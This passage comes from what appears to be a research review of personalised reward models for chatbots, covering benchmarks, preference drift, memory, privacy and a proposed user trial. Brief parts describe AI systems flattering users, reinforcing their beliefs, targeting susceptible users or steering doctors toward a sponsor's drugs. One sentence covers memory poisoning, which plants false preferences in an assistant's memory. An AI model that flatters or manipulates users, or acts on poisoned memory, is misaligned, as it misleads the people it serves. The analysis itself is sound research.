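Ma and colleagues conclude that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user. Their ratings don't quite support this, because the rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. A reward model can therefore identify some of the preferred responses by their general quality. The people who asked the questions never saw the responses, so the benchmark measures agreement with a list of their needs rather than with their actual choices.

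The best accuracy was 75.9%, which Gemini 3 Flash reached on the lifestyle questions without seeing any profiles. When it was given the list of points to cover, its accuracy was about 98–99%. Reward models became less accurate when the raw profile was pasted into the prompt. They did better when another model first turned the profile into a list of likely wishes, and were often more accurate than with no profile.

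The team also trained its own reward models on Chatbot Arena choices. The table averages the models' accuracy over the three subjects. GPO uses a small transformer to predict preferences from examples, and PAL mixes several typical sets of preferences.

| Method | 3 billion parameters: no profile | Profile | 8 billion parameters: no profile | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
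| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

The best result comes from a Bradley-Terry model without a profile. But Bradley-Terry did 11 points worse with the larger base model, which suggests training problems affected these results more than personalisation did. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the version without a profile had some information about the user. Because each person contributes only one question, the team had to adapt methods designed to learn from many choices by the same user. The benchmark is a better test of using a profile than of fitting a reward model to one person's labels.

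The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark was only weakly related to the quality of the responses they helped produce. The team used six reward models, first to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model and then to train that model with PPO. A larger language model judged the results against each person's list. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for choosing responses and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

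These correlations were higher than those for PersonalRewardBench, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.14. But with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The benchmark did identify the reward model that gave the best responses, but the least accurate of the six came second in both tests, so choosing a reward model by its benchmark score would be risky.

### When preferences change

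All of these tests treat a person's preferences as fixed. A reward model that fits someone's choices from January may be wrong by June.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed human data. In the study, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences, such as those about food, planning and work, roughly every two weeks for 13 weeks. They also described a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated the same six again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 experiences with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least 3 points on a 7-point scale. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency, and none of the ratings concerned chatbot responses.

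The team used these results to build a benchmark of 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion might mention becoming a chief executive and from then on prefer direct advice without ever saying so. The model must then choose among five responses, one of which often suits the old preference.

The best of the 25 models in the main test was right 52.8% of the time. The team had removed any question that one of five models could answer without the history, which partly explains the low scores. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for preferences that had changed than for ones that hadn't, so most errors had little to do with change. But when a model was wrong, it chose the outdated response slightly more often than chance.

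Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. Given only the relevant conversations, the models scored 27% and 58%. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. Models can evidently use a change that the user states, but they often fail to infer one from a life event.

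Evidence from real users' writing suggests that information about a user becomes less useful as it ages. *WASP* (2026) gave a language model samples of a person's earlier product reviews or research abstracts and measured how well it predicted later ones. Recent samples helped more than old ones in both datasets. The person's oldest samples had about half the advantage over a stranger's writing that their recent samples had in one dataset, and less than a tenth in the other. People also move on to new subjects, so this doesn't show that their preferences changed.

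The tests closest to updating a reward model use simulated preference changes, as ARF-RLHF's did. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), 75% of users gradually reversed their preferences over three rounds and then kept the new ones. Every method did much worse during the change. Afterwards, PEARL, which sometimes tries uncertain options to learn more, scored 3.6 points higher than a method that always picked the apparent best. *CAPTURE* (2026) includes a study of 40 real participants over two to three weeks, alongside 480 synthetic users. That is probably too short for most lasting changes. None of these studies fitted a reward model to real people's choices and tested it on the same people months later.

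Labels can also go out of date because people later learn how good a response was. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings, especially of accuracy and relevance, after acting on a chatbot's answer. Their tastes may not have changed, so a system that treated every revised rating as a change of taste could learn the wrong preferences.

Using only recent labels keeps a model current but leaves it with less data. A user who supplies five labels a month would need ten months to provide the 50 labels that the Reddit test used for each new user.

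### Memory or a personal reward model?

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) reports that many consumer chatbots personalise their answers using earlier conversations, and that some also use other sources such as browser history. Memory changes the language model's input, so it does not require a separate reward model for each user. It is unclear whether any company also trains per-user reward models.

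A shared reward model can take a user's profile or saved instructions as part of the prompt, so a per-user reward model has to beat a shared model that has this information, not just one that lacks it. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) gives some evidence that a shared model with a profile can do as well as a per-user one. Its ranking model used a profile of each person's past content but none of their preference labels, and it matched VPL, the strongest of the six personal reward models it was compared with. The test scored responses by how many words they shared with the person's own text, so it may not reflect what people would choose.

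Memory systems can also fail to retrieve the relevant messages. In HorizonBench, replacing the full history with ten retrieved messages lowered accuracy for all five models tested. Standard keyword search found the conversation about the life event only 18.5% of the time, less often than random selection would have. Keyword search relies on words related to the question, and someone who mentions a new job may say nothing about how they want advice.

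### Costs of following each user

To measure how personalisation affects general ability, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately on each user's choices. The loss of up to 20% mentioned earlier occurred on the two simulated datasets. On the Reddit summaries, safety and reasoning scores barely changed, but personalisation also brought little benefit. The loss seems to be greatest where users differ most, which is also where personalisation can help most. Fitting a few weights on top of a frozen network might do less damage.

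None of these comparisons measured flattery or the reinforcement of users' beliefs. A shared reward model can learn to favour agreement with whatever opinion the user states, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. But if annotators are split evenly between two political views, their preferences for hearing their own view roughly cancel out when the user hasn't stated one. A personal model lacks this balance, so it could learn to favour the user's side even on neutral questions. Dong and colleagues list filter bubbles and polarisation among the risks, and simulations by Williams and colleagues show how a system could target a few susceptible users. How often this would happen with real users is unknown.

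Per-user reward models also create privacy risks. Zhang and colleagues warn that a learned summary of a user could expose details the user never mentioned, and that someone could use it for surveillance or targeted persuasion. They suggest keeping personal parameters on the user's device or adding noise to them. Because noise hides individual details, it would probably also make the model less personal.

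*CAPTURE* deals with memory poisoning, an attack in which someone plants false preferences in an assistant's memory. An assistant that updates quickly follows real changes in preferences sooner, but it is also easier to mislead.

Per-user models also need labels from each new user. In Dong and colleagues' tests with simulated users, GPO used only 30 to 300 pairs from each new user and came close to the performance of models trained on 100,000 pairs. Most people will never label 30 pairs, and the Community Alignment results show that fitting weights to five labels can be worse than not personalising. The developer can reduce this risk by starting everyone with the shared weights and allowing larger changes only as labels accumulate.

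### Limiting what a personal model can change

One way to limit the damage is to cap the personal part of the reward. Suppose the system adds a personal adjustment of at most c in either direction to each response's shared reward. The adjustments can then reverse the order of two responses only if their shared rewards differ by less than 2c. With c = 0.25, the gap must be less than 0.5, which means the higher-scoring response has less than a 62% chance of winning under the shared model.

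A large gap between two answers' shared scores can keep a personal adjustment from putting a harmful answer ahead, but important differences may not produce large gaps. If half of the annotators miss a medical error, for example, the gap is small, and a personal adjustment could put the dangerous answer ahead. The developer would still need separate safety and accuracy checks that personal preferences can't override.

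Freedman proposes a more democratic limit, in which a language model writes several varied responses, different people's reward models rank them, and a vote picks the winner. The vote is an instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular response and transfers its votes until one wins, so near-copies of a response don't split its support. An answer that appeals to only one user, or exploits a flaw in one reward model, would have trouble winning.

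A user who gets the jury's choice loses most of the benefit of personalisation. As a compromise, the jury could reject unacceptable responses and the user's own model could choose among the rest. The jury also needs reward models that differ from one another, but in the Community Alignment study, which Freedman co-wrote, the fitted personal models were nearly the same as the shared one.

Collina and colleagues argue that competition can make personalisation good for users even when AI companies have other aims. A drug manufacturer's medical assistant, for instance, may want to steer doctors towards its own products. In their model, companies first decide how their assistants will behave, and each user then picks the assistant that serves them best. The main assumption is that a company's interests can be divided among its users, and that each user's interests are a positive mixture of the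 companies' interests in that user:

$$u_i = \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\, v_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge 0$$

Here u_i is how well things go for user i, and v_ij is how well user i's decision turns out for company j.

Suppose user i gets worse advice than an assistant devoted to their interests could give using information that every company has. Better advice would raise u_i, so it must raise v_ij for at least one company. With personalisation, that company can offer the better assistant to user i alone and win their business without affecting anyone else, so the original situation was not stable. Without personalisation, the company has to offer the same assistant to everyone, and it may lose more from other users' decisions than it gains from user i's. The team gives an example in which all users end up with almost no useful information.

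The assumption held approximately when the team treated language models as the companies and treated demographic groups in an opinion survey as the users. The theorem also requires users to know which assistant serves them best. Users who mistake flattery for good advice would reward the companies that flatter them, and personalisation would make the flattery more effective. The argument applies to any way of treating users differently, including memory, so it does not favour per-user reward models over other methods.

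### A trial that could settle the question

A trial would need real users, and every version of the assistant should have the same language model and the same amount of training. Users would compare responses without knowing which version wrote them. The versions could be:

- a shared reward model with no information about the user
- the same model with the user's saved instructions and a summary of past conversations
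- a reward model fitted to the user's own labels
- a reward model fitted to another user's labels

A trial could compare the user's own reward model with another user's, to show whether the personal weights matter, and with the version that has saved instructions, to show whether the weights are worth the extra effort. About 2,200 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 53% to 47%. Because one person's answers tend to resemble each other, the trial would need more, perhaps 300 users with 20 comparisons each.

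The researchers could randomly assign users to supply 5, 20 or 50 labels to find out how many are enough. They could also ask everyone to repeat some comparisons a few weeks later to see how consistent people are. Users could rate some answers again after acting on them, while independent experts check the answers for errors, flattery and unsafe advice. After six months, the researchers could update half the users' reward models and leave the rest unchanged to measure the benefit of tracking real changes in preference.
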